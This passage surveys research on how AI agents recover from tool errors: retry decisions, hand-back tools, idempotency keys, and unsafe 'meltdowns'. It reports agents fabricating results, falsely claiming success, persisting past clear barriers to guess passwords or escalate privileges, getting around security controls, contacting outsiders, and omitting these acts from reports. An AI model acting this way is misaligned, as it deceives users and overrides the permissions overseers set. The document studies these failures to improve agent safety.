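When these agents wrongly continued in the three categories where the reason to stop emerged during the work, that reason had already appeared in a tool result in 74% of runs. The scoring is strict, however, because an agent would still fail if it chose one source, carried out the requested action and mentioned its doubts.

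User pressure can make an agent abandon a correct conclusion. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included tasks in which a contact had both a current phone number and an old one marked as no longer in use. Some models, including GPT-5.1, worked out that the old number had expired but used it after a simulated user insisted. In another set of tasks, a customer gave an email address that matched an account but a name that didn't. Models handled between 12% (gpt-oss-120b) and 73% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of these tasks safely.

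### Checking answers with code

If agents often miss bad data, software can check their answers before the user receives them. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a language model whether each answer looked fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, because the model had no reliable way to judge. They replaced this with four narrower checks:

- **Source of the values:** Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
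- **Missing values:** If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
- **Recalculation:** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs. This runs before a rejection for missing values in the tool results, since a correct total may not appear in any of them.
- **Change of question:** A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

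The agent gets a rejected answer back with a correction and can revise it once. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also supervises the agent's steps after an error appears.

With the full system, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the language model's check for a change of question, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Neither improvement can be attributed entirely to the code, because the supervisor was active in both versions and may have prevented some fabrications before there was an answer to check.

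The system helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the final language-model check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no checks. One reason is that the system acts only after an error. Partial data produce no error message, so in 224 of 324 runs it never acted.

Running the checks every time wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent in the revenue example adds up the half of the rows it received and reports $32,000. The recalculation uses the same rows and gets the same total, so the answer passes. The code checks only that the answer follows from the data, so it doesn't detect that half the data are missing. Similarly, an instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but left it at about 40% with partial data because the agents didn't know that their answers were unsupported.

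Finding missing rows requires information from outside the result. The harness could get a count of matching rows from the database and compare it with the number of rows it received. This would catch rows lost on the way to the agent, but not a whole region missing from the table, since the count would omit it too. Losing rows on the way is common. Dip and colleagues requested more records from 14 public research services than each allows at once, and six returned fewer without an error.

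The harness can also remove data, and an agent can't notice a problem in a field it never receives. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines a working system that shortened any tool result longer than 6,000 characters. In 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. One field in those shortened results reached the model only 4.7% of the time, while another reached it 99.3%.

Clear labels help when the tool or harness knows that a result is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents wrongly presented partial results as complete in 62% of answers when the tool's wording was misleading, and in none when the wording was clear. The label makes an implicit fault explicit, and agents are much better at noticing explicit faults.

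## Choosing to retry, change course or stop

Once an agent notices a fault, it can repeat the call, try something else, or stop and report the problem. The right choice depends mainly on how likely another attempt is to work, and each failed attempt is evidence about that.

### A rule for retrying

Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, V the value of the result, and c the cost of the attempt in time, money and risk. A retry is worthwhile as long as

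p × V > c

and the agent should revise p after each failure.

Suppose the sales agent's query times out, and that such timeouts are equally likely to be transient or permanent. If the fault is transient, each retry succeeds half the time. If it is permanent, no retry succeeds. The first retry therefore has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of working. If it fails, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the fault is transient:

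P(transient | one failed retry) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The denominator adds up the two ways in which the retry could have failed. After n failed retries, the chance is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is transient | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

If an attempt uses resources worth an eighth as much as the result, the agent should retry up to twice and then give up, because the second retry has a 1/6 chance of success and the third has a 1/10 chance, which is less than 1/8. Two retries clear the fault 3/8 of the time, and unlimited retries would clear it half the time.

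V should be the gain from a successful retry over the agent's best alternative. If a finance spreadsheet has the same total, a successful retry only saves the effort of opening the spreadsheet, so the agent should switch sooner. The error message also changes the starting odds that a retry will work. After "access forbidden", even one retry may not be worthwhile.

Failures don't always lower p, either. Suppose a transient fault always blocks exactly two calls. A permanent fault would block them too, so the first two failures don't help the agent tell which kind it faces. A third failure would show that the fault is permanent. An agent that gave up after two would have stopped one call too early.

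### Repairing the wrong problem

Retrying is pointless if the agent has misunderstood what went wrong. For each of 1,184 failed coding runs in *Failure as a Process*, annotators marked the point after which the agent made no successful correction, then classified what the agent mostly did for the rest of the run.

| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
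|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem used more steps than any other behaviour, although it wasn't the most common. It accounted for 39% of the steps agents took after a run had become unrecoverable.

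In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder. Its command created the folder and then called sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command returned an error because sudo was not installed. The agent already had administrator rights, but it concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and built a substitute in its home directory. Each later step would have been sensible if that diagnosis had been correct.

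Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, so errors alone don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and the researchers suggest limiting how long agents keep trying. These medians only weakly support a limit, because a successful recovery ends as soon as it works, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or the run ends. Failed recoveries would therefore last longer even if the twelfth step were as likely to work as the fifth. To set a limit well, a developer would need to know how often recoveries that have already lasted 12 steps still succeed.

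The researchers also found that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Timing may explain some of this difference. Half of the failed runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

### Errors that explain themselves

Agents do much better when an error shows them what to change. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks using copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents wrote short programs to call these services. A run passed if it made all the required changes to the service's data and no others.

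A judge model then looked for errors in 4,032 of the runs. Agents recovered most often from execution errors, at a rate of 54.8% when they had documentation for the service. This rate appears to be the share of runs with an execution error that still passed. No run passed if the agent had chosen the wrong endpoint (the address of an operation).

This is evidence against the idea that agents fail whenever they hit an error. With documentation, runs with an execution error failed about 45% of the time, against about 33% for all runs. The ratio of the two rates, or concentration, is roughly 1.4, which is fairly mild, especially as harder tasks probably produce more errors.

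But execution errors in *Agent-Diff* are the agent's own mistakes, such as malformed output or code that crashes. The agent usually gets an immediate message about text it has just written and can edit. The 54.8% figure therefore shows that agents can often fix their own code, but provides little evidence about whether they can recover from faults in their tools.

The documentation also raised the recovery rate for wrong parameters by 21.3 percentage points. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a Box "hub", a feature newer than most of the models' training data. Without documentation, it tried an older feature, got empty responses and claimed success. It found the right operations and completed the task when it had the documentation.

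For eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent repeated a failed action unchanged scored between 11 and 36 points lower than runs without such a retry. Pysklo and colleagues warn that harder tasks may cause both the retries and the low scores. A copy of a service that is working normally will reject the same bad request every time, so this result isn't evidence against retrying after a timeout. Agents waited before retrying in only 0.3% of the runs with any recovery attempt, but waiting would have resolved few of the errors.

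### Continuing after the evidence is in

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop once they have good reason to. They took 102 bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and added one of 12 kinds of obstacle to each run.

| Type of obstacle | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier (six kinds) | The source files are read-only and belong to the administrator | Report what help the task needs |
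| Limit on testing (three) | The agent can't read the test files | Save the fix and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault (two) | The test environment refuses two calls, then recovers | Try again |
| Mismatch (one) | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

Fixed rules determined the step at which the agent had enough evidence to recognise the obstacle. For read-only source files, for example, this was once an edit had been refused and the agent had either seen that the files belonged to the administrator or failed to change their permissions. A lost connection counted as permanent only after three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of the fault blocked exactly two.

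The experiment covered eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run. When agents met a persistent barrier, they gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls. They used all 80 steps in 33.5% of the runs, while about 1.5% of runs without an obstacle reached a limit.

The agents could have finished honestly, because their ordinary completion tool let them mark a fix as unverified and explain why. Some of the later unsafe workarounds, such as guessing passwords, came only after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

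By this point p, the chance of success in the retry rule, was close to zero, though the evidence did not prove that every possible workaround would fail. An agent may still continue if it assumes that extra steps use no resources, because any chance of success then seems worth taking. An agent can therefore persist too long because it underestimates the resources an attempt uses, as well as because it overestimates the chance of success.

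### Letting the agent hand the task back

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with one more tool, which let the agent end the run by sending a person a description of the problem and the help it needed. They prompted the agent to use this tool for persistent barriers that it couldn't resolve itself.

| Model | Tasks solved without an obstacle | Used all steps at a barrier, basic tools | Used all steps, with the hand-back tool | Handed the task back |
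|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

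In runs where the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the new tool, the share that used up every step fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it, and the average number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents took the same time to gather the evidence, so the change affected what they did with it. The tool may have made stopping more attractive by giving the agent an acceptable alternative to a fix, but the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of the instructions that came with it.

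Stronger coding models aren't consistently better at deciding when to stop. The two strongest models in the table never ran out of steps, and the two weakest rarely did. The Qwen models usually submitted their work as unverified, which is acceptable under the study's rules.

Encouraging agents to stop can make some stop too soon. When the test environment failed temporarily, ten of 816 runs with the hand-back tool ended without a fix, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra, and all ten first hit the fault in the file editor. Agents that continued often switched to the command line, so retrying the file editor was not essential.

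These ten runs had little effect on the overall results. Without the hand-back tool, the eight models solved 61.5% and 60.0% of tasks under the two temporary faults, compared with 60.8% when nothing went wrong. They had far more trouble recognising when to give up than handling brief faults.

A person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has already done. A judge model rated 74.1% of the hand-back messages as sufficient to act on. Nearly all described the obstacle fully, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had made and tested.

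### The same error in a different place

What an agent does after an error depends on more than the error's wording. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, varying where the error appeared in the conversation, whether it came with a sentence of advice, and whether the failed call stayed in the history.

Their first experiment used six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters and 60 invented scenarios. When a transient error appeared in its usual place, inside the tool's result, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The researchers then removed the failed call and restated the error as a note in the user's earlier message. With this change, the same five models almost always chose the right action for transient and fixable errors.

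Moving the error helped five models even without advice, but it also made two models less likely to stop after a permanent error. Both effects would occur if moving the error made models more likely to call tools in general, so the improvement doesn't show that the models got better at telling faults apart.

Results for the two Llama models show how much the error's placement can matter. After a permanent error in its usual place, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and put the error in the earlier message with advice to stop, it stopped in only 2%. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped in 100%. With the failed call removed, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept going in all 60 cases, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again."

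A second experiment compared these two forms across all 13 models. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message was better by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. But the difference was close to zero without the two Llama models that had the stopping problem. One Qwen model did slightly worse, so no single placement was best for every model.

The researchers then built the new-message form into the software that runs the model. This change raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from Kraishan's study.

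The software had to infer the kind of fault from the wording of the error, and it gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version of the harness that knew exactly which fault the testers had injected did better still, by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put its advice inside the tool's result, where advice had generally helped less. Good information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the model receives it.

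In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. In all 12 runs with the new software, the agent made one request and reported the refusal. Without the software, the agent based on Qwen3 32B reported the problem in three of its six runs and wrote a file of invented data in the other three.

### Is the weakness in the model or the harness?

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that both the model and the harness affect whether an agent stops. With identical basic tools, Kimi K2.5 used up all its steps in 87.1% of runs with a persistent barrier and GPT-5.6 Terra in none, so the model clearly matters. Adding a tool and a few instructions reduced Kimi's figure to 13.8% with no further training. A test with only one harness could therefore have made Kimi look either almost incapable of stopping or fairly good at it.

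Sensitivity to placement is still a weakness of the model, because a model with sound judgement would make the same choice wherever it found the error. The harness can compensate for this weakness without removing it, and developers can change a harness much faster than they can retrain a model.

As with ToolMaze's warning prompt, a large improvement from a small change in the harness suggests that the model already had some of the necessary ability. This evidence is weaker when the harness supplies the answer. If the harness adds a note that a retry should work, and the model retries, it has followed advice rather than diagnosed the fault.

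Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test on Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model that used the hand-back tool least. They added a monitor to the harness to detect combinations of evidence, such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a failed attempt to change its permissions. When the monitor detected such a combination, it repeated the evidence to the model and offered a partly completed hand-back message. It used only information the model had already received, and left the decision to the model.

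On 102 new coding tasks with persistent barriers, the monitor raised the share of runs that the model handed back from 16.3% to 42.5%. After a hand-back, the harness removed the obstacle once and let the model continue, so the share of runs that ended with a working fix also rose, from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without an obstacle was almost unchanged, at 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. At least in these cases, the model had the evidence but didn't act on it without the monitor.

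The gains were largest when the evidence was clear. When the model couldn't edit the source files, hand-backs rose from 4 of 102 runs to 79. When the connection to the test environment was lost, they fell from 62 to 59. The monitor sent no reminders for lost connections, because repeated connection failures alone can't show whether an outage is temporary. The harness would have to get that information elsewhere, for example from the service's status page, because neither a better reminder nor a better model could determine it from the error messages.

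## Repairing actions that were partly carried out

Suppose an agent sends a $1,200 payment for a supplier's invoice and gets a timeout instead of a confirmation. The payment may have failed, it may have gone through before the confirmation was lost, or it may still be in progress. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't tell which one occurred.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes an agent can make at this point. It can send the payment again, assume the payment worked, or try to cancel it without knowing whether there is anything to cancel.

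| Agent's choice | The payment never happened | It happened, but the reply got lost | It is still in progress and will go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Assume it worked | Never paid | Paid once | Paid once |
| Request a refund | The supplier refunds money it never received | Refunded, so the agent can start again | The refund may come before the payment |

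No choice is safe in every column, and the agent doesn't know which column applies. Looking the payment up first solves the problem in the first two columns. In the third, the lookup finds nothing, so the agent pays again, and the original payment goes through a minute later. The agent could also stop and tell someone, which avoids a second payment but leaves that person to find out what happened.

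Databases have the same problem, but only briefly, because their machines run a recovery protocol that settles the outcome. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an outside tool runs no such protocol with the agent. The outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to resolve it.

### Four remedies from databases and distributed systems

The first remedy is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The agent might label the payment "invoice-4471" and send the same label with every retry. The service carries out the payment at most once per label and returns the original result for any repeat. Retrying the payment is then safe in all three columns, provided that the service honours the key and the agent doesn't change it.

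The second is a durable log. Before sending the payment, the harness writes to disk that it is about to pay invoice 4471, and it adds a second entry once the confirmation arrives. If the harness crashes in between, it finds the first entry without a confirmation when it restarts. That entry identifies the payment the harness needs to check, but not whether it went through.

That check is the third remedy, reconciliation, which means querying the target system to find out what happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, warn against checking only that a record exists, since an interrupted update can leave an invoice record with fields missing. Their checks can also return "unknown", because some services take time to show a new record.

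A check can't detect a failure if success would have produced the same result. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to move a user's files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. A successful move would also have emptied the old folder, so the agent should have looked for the files in the new one.

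The fourth remedy is compensation, which means taking a new action, such as a refund, to reverse the effect of an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on the saga, an older database technique that splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating operation. If a transaction fails, the software runs the compensating operations for the transactions already finished.

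Compensation cannot always undo the effects of an action. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip over budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Compensation can also succeed but come too late, for instance when a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether compensation is possible, and requires explicit authorisation for irreversible ones, such as sending an email.

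Agents often can't use these remedies because their tools don't support them. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. They found that the protocol's standard labels give only coarse hints about a tool's behaviour and can't fully express any of the guarantees needed to rule out these failures. Researchers have also done little work on how agents can undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

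### What the safeguards do in a harness

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured the effect of several of these remedies in one harness. Xu collected 96 responses in which two language models proposed adding an alert, updating a ticket or changing a case's status. Xu then replayed the responses through different versions of the harness while injecting faults, such as a crash just after an action took effect. A separate record at the target system showed what had actually happened. No model ran during the trials, so they test only the harness, not a model's judgement after a fault.

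There were 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The full version of the harness combined keys, a durable log and reconciliation. In 200 trials per platform that involved a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117.

The simpler versions would probably have done worse if every action had been equally easy to repeat. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, they repeated all the alerts and ticket updates but none of the case changes, for a total of 66 out of 100 actions. A case change worked only if the case still had its old status, so the target rejected the second request. A condition like this can prevent duplicates without a key.

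When Xu switched off only reconciliation, the harness still repeated no actions, but it couldn't determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 crashes that came after an action had taken effect. With reconciliation on, it resolved all 100. In the payment example, a harness with keys but no reconciliation would never pay twice, but it might be unable to tell the manager whether the supplier has the money.

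When Xu removed the log and related record-keeping, the target had carried out the action in all 170 trials, but the harness had no final record of any of them. The harness also recovered in only 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300. Xu removed four related features together, so this test can't show which of them mattered.

The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, though on Windows the median time per action rose by only about 0.09 seconds, which is little compared with the time a language model often takes to respond. At the 95th percentile, the increase was 1.3 seconds. The full version also did not mark an action as complete until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

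These results show that the safeguards worked as designed when the target supported them. They don't predict how often a real harness would repeat an action, because Xu built both the harness and the target, and all the trials reused the same 24 cases. The trials ran on two operating systems but tested the same implementation on both.

### How much depends on the model

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested live models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li compared each run with a record of every action that took effect. For six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones, the table gives the share of runs in which an action happened more times than it should have.

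| What happened to the action | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the agent got a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The agent got a timeout, and the action took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first row, the frontier models usually looked the action up before deciding whether to repeat it. In the third row, this failed because the lookup came too early. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action still caused a duplicate, mostly on services that are slow to show new records. They waited for the delay stated in the documentation, but counted it from the timeout, when the original request hadn't yet taken effect.

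The fourth row doesn't really test recovery, because the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no fault to notice. Only an idempotency key on the first request can prevent the duplicate.

Li also proved that checking alone can't solve the problem of late actions. Suppose a payment request times out at time t₀. In one case it never executes, and in the other it executes at t₀ + δ. Before then, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must pay again by some time t₀ + T. However long T is, δ can be longer, and the agent will then also pay again in the second case before the original payment goes through.

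Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every late action took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour succeeded in 84% of runs, which took about 50 minutes each on average. With keys available for every action, agents succeeded in 92% of runs under the same delays, in less than a minute on average.

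Adding keys to every service cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4% with no change to the models. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without specific instructions to. None of the 432 retries of late actions that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

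A prompt's wording can affect whether a model chooses the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key for a timed-out request along with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions, it retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time.

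Where no key is available, a model can still avoid a duplicate by asking a person for help. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of Li's late actions, compared with 46% to 72% for the other frontier models. When a service offered no way to look up an action, frontier models asked the simulated human operator for help in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When an up-to-date lookup was available, they relied on it and duplicated the action in 28%. A lookup that can't show pending requests can therefore lead to more duplicates than having no lookup. However, the simulated operator could see the true outcome of every failed request, which a real person might not be able to do.

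Most of these duplicates are poor evidence that models are bad at recovery. When a request arrives late or is delivered twice, even a skilled agent cannot finish the job reliably without a key. A lost reply is a fairer test, and strong models did very well on it, helped somewhat by a sentence at the end of every task asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates from faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the frontier models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

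Agents' reports to users were a clearer weakness. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. An agent can't report a duplicate it has no way to detect, but after a timeout it could say that the request might still go through.

Automatic retries in the harness can make recovery worse. When Li added the kind that many software libraries use, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The harness repeated the action before the model received any sign of an error.

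### Actions that stop halfway

An action with several steps can also stop partway through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares faults before, during and after such actions. It pairs every faulted run with a fault-free run and measures recovery only where the fault-free run succeeded. The table covers Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four workflows.

| Recovery policy | Fault before the action | Fault halfway through | Reply lost afterwards |
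|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Repeat it with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check first, then repeat if necessary | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Repairing a partly completed action requires accurate information about the damage and a permitted way to fix it. A simple retry worked as well as the other policies when the action failed before changing anything, but the two policies that repeat the call without checking never recovered when it failed halfway through. The policy that checks first recovered only in a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new version of a service already existed and switch traffic to it. It failed in another workflow because it had no step for removing a lock file left by the version-control program Git, and in a third because its check couldn't detect the parts of a file that had already arrived in storage.

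The results for keys are less informative than they look because none of these four services honoured them. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 of their test workflows honour keys, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33.2% to 97.2%. They didn't repeat this test for actions that stopped halfway, but Li's results suggest that keys could help with those too. In Li's version, a service that received the same key again resumed the interrupted batch where it had stopped, and duplicates from such batches fell from 25% to zero.

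### Restoring an earlier state on a computer

Some agents operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. After a mistake, such an agent can try to put the computer back as it was and continue from there. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) tested this by interrupting successful runs partway and having an agent make a wrong move. An agent then continued, and it counted as having restored the earlier state only if the screen matched and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task. The replay was necessary because some changes, such as an edited settings file, might not show on the screen.

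Agents rarely restored the earlier state without an instruction to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored it in 27.0% of cases when allowed up to two steps, but in only 6.4% when allowed up to ten. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. More steps may lower success because an agent can undo its mistake, then continue the task and move past the state that the test requires. The test counts this as a failure, although a user would be happy with it. When the researchers explicitly asked for restoration, success was about 18 percentage points higher on average, so the agents were able to restore the state more often than they did by default.

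A failed restoration can mislead the agent. In one task, the agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman, and the font menu was open in the earlier state. After the restoration, a terminal window covered the screen and the menu was no longer visible, but the agent scrolled down to look for the font as if the menu were still there. In another task, the mouse pointer happened to rest on the right-align button after the restoration, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

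The harness probably contributed to these mistakes. After each attempt, it removed the later steps from the agent's history and told the agent that the environment had been recovered, even if the restoration had failed. The agents should still have looked at the new screenshot. Li found a similar effect when a harness told the agent it would check actions before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help less often, and its rate of duplicates from late actions rose from 50% to 71%.

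Restoring earlier states had mixed effects on task success. The best version raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 39.4% to 44.3%, averaged over three runs. In a separate test, the success rate of EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically to operate computers, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. That drop is within the variation between its runs, but EvoCUA-32B also restored earlier states much less reliably than Qwen3.5-9B, so its attempts more often left the computer in a new wrong state.

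## Harm done while trying to recover

The failed recoveries described so far mostly left a task unfinished, duplicated an action or misled the user. The outage studies raise the more serious possibility that agents do their worst damage while trying to get past an error. Testing this requires comparing how often agents cause harm during recovery with how often they cause it when nothing has gone wrong. The 92% figure lacked that comparison.

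### Unsafe behaviour after harmless errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents short tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a web page, and compared versions containing one of seven injected errors with versions without the error. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows an ordinary error, with no attacker involved.

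GPT-5 ran in four harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. Seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI ran in one or two of these, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code in a pilot of 80 runs. A grading model then searched the trajectories for 13 behaviours in five groups:

- searching far beyond the task
- misreporting what happened
- contacting outsiders without permission
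- weakening or getting around security controls
- accessing or disclosing private information

Agents showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%). They left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Even when a behaviour succeeded, they left it out 41% of the time.

The rate depended heavily on the error. The table leaves out the Claude pilot.

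| Error | Runs | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses the request because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| A file requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| A local file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| The agent lacks permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| A web page does not exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| A web page arrives incomplete | 180 | 14.4% |
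| A script needs a component that does not exist | 180 | 10.6% |

The two low rates may be due to the agent having little reason to look for a workaround. In the script task, the user asked whether the script had run, so an agent that reported the error had fully answered the question. The incomplete page came with no error message, so the agent may not have noticed that anything was missing. In the other five scenarios, the agent knew that it couldn't get what the user wanted in the normal way. Errors may therefore be dangerous mainly when reporting them honestly would leave the task undone.

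Jha and colleagues also graded 406 successful runs without an error. They found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, which means about 0.25% of these runs were affected. Runs without errors had 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 in runs with errors.

This baseline leaves out clean runs that failed, which might have been riskier. The study's design implies 528 clean runs, so about 122 were not graded. Even if all of them had contained unsafe behaviour, the rate for clean runs would have been 23%, still far below 64.9%, so the errors triggered the behaviour.

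However, the clean runs gave the agents little opportunity to misbehave. If the agent is allowed to read a file, there is no access control to get around, and if a web page loads, there is no reason to search for copies. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents have worse judgement during recovery than in other situations where following a rule would keep them from their goal.

GPT-5 behaved unsafely at all four levels of reasoning effort that the researchers tried, and some behaviours, including attempts to gain elevated privileges, generally became more common as effort increased. Five of the 13 behaviours also became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and from the smallest GPT-5.4 model to the largest, while the other eight did not. The five all involved searching too widely or weakening security, which more capable models are better able to do.

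### Permissions, grading and the meaning of "unsafe"

The 64.9% figure comes from tests in which Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code had full access to files and the command line, with nobody to approve their commands. Jha and colleagues argue that many people use these agents this way. An agent that had to ask before each sensitive command would probably have done less harm, though it might have planned the same actions.

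Some of the severity ratings are also debatable. In the permission scenario, the agent's account could use administrator rights without a password. The study rated any attempt to use these rights to reach a protected file as at least medium severity, but some users would assume that an agent given these rights was allowed to use them. Searching public archives broadly for a missing dataset could also count as medium severity, as could drafting an email to the dataset's owner without sending it.

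The study could count a behaviour even if the agent only planned it. Based on its figures for GPT-5, about 70% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours succeeded in the HAL harness and about 45% in Claw Code. The agents' emails were simulated, so none reached a real person.

In some meltdowns, the agent gave up early and misreported the result, which is closer to fabrication than to breaking a rule in order to finish. When a web page didn't exist, for example, the most common problem with GPT-5 in Codex was a false or unsupported claim, which occurred 80 times in 120 runs. Codex's affected runs in this scenario were on average 94% shorter than its clean runs.

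The grading was fairly reliable. On 260 behaviours, the grading model matched human experts on category 96.5% of the time and on severity 89.2% of the time. But when a second model graded 150 of the affected runs, it found a meltdown in only 82% of them. Applying that figure to the main result would lower it from 65% to about 53%, ignoring any cases the first grader missed, so doubts about grading affect the size of the result much more than its direction.

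In one run during the study's preparation, a GPT-5.2 agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website and then collected many unrelated files, including a publicly available safety benchmark that contained requests about bioweapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.
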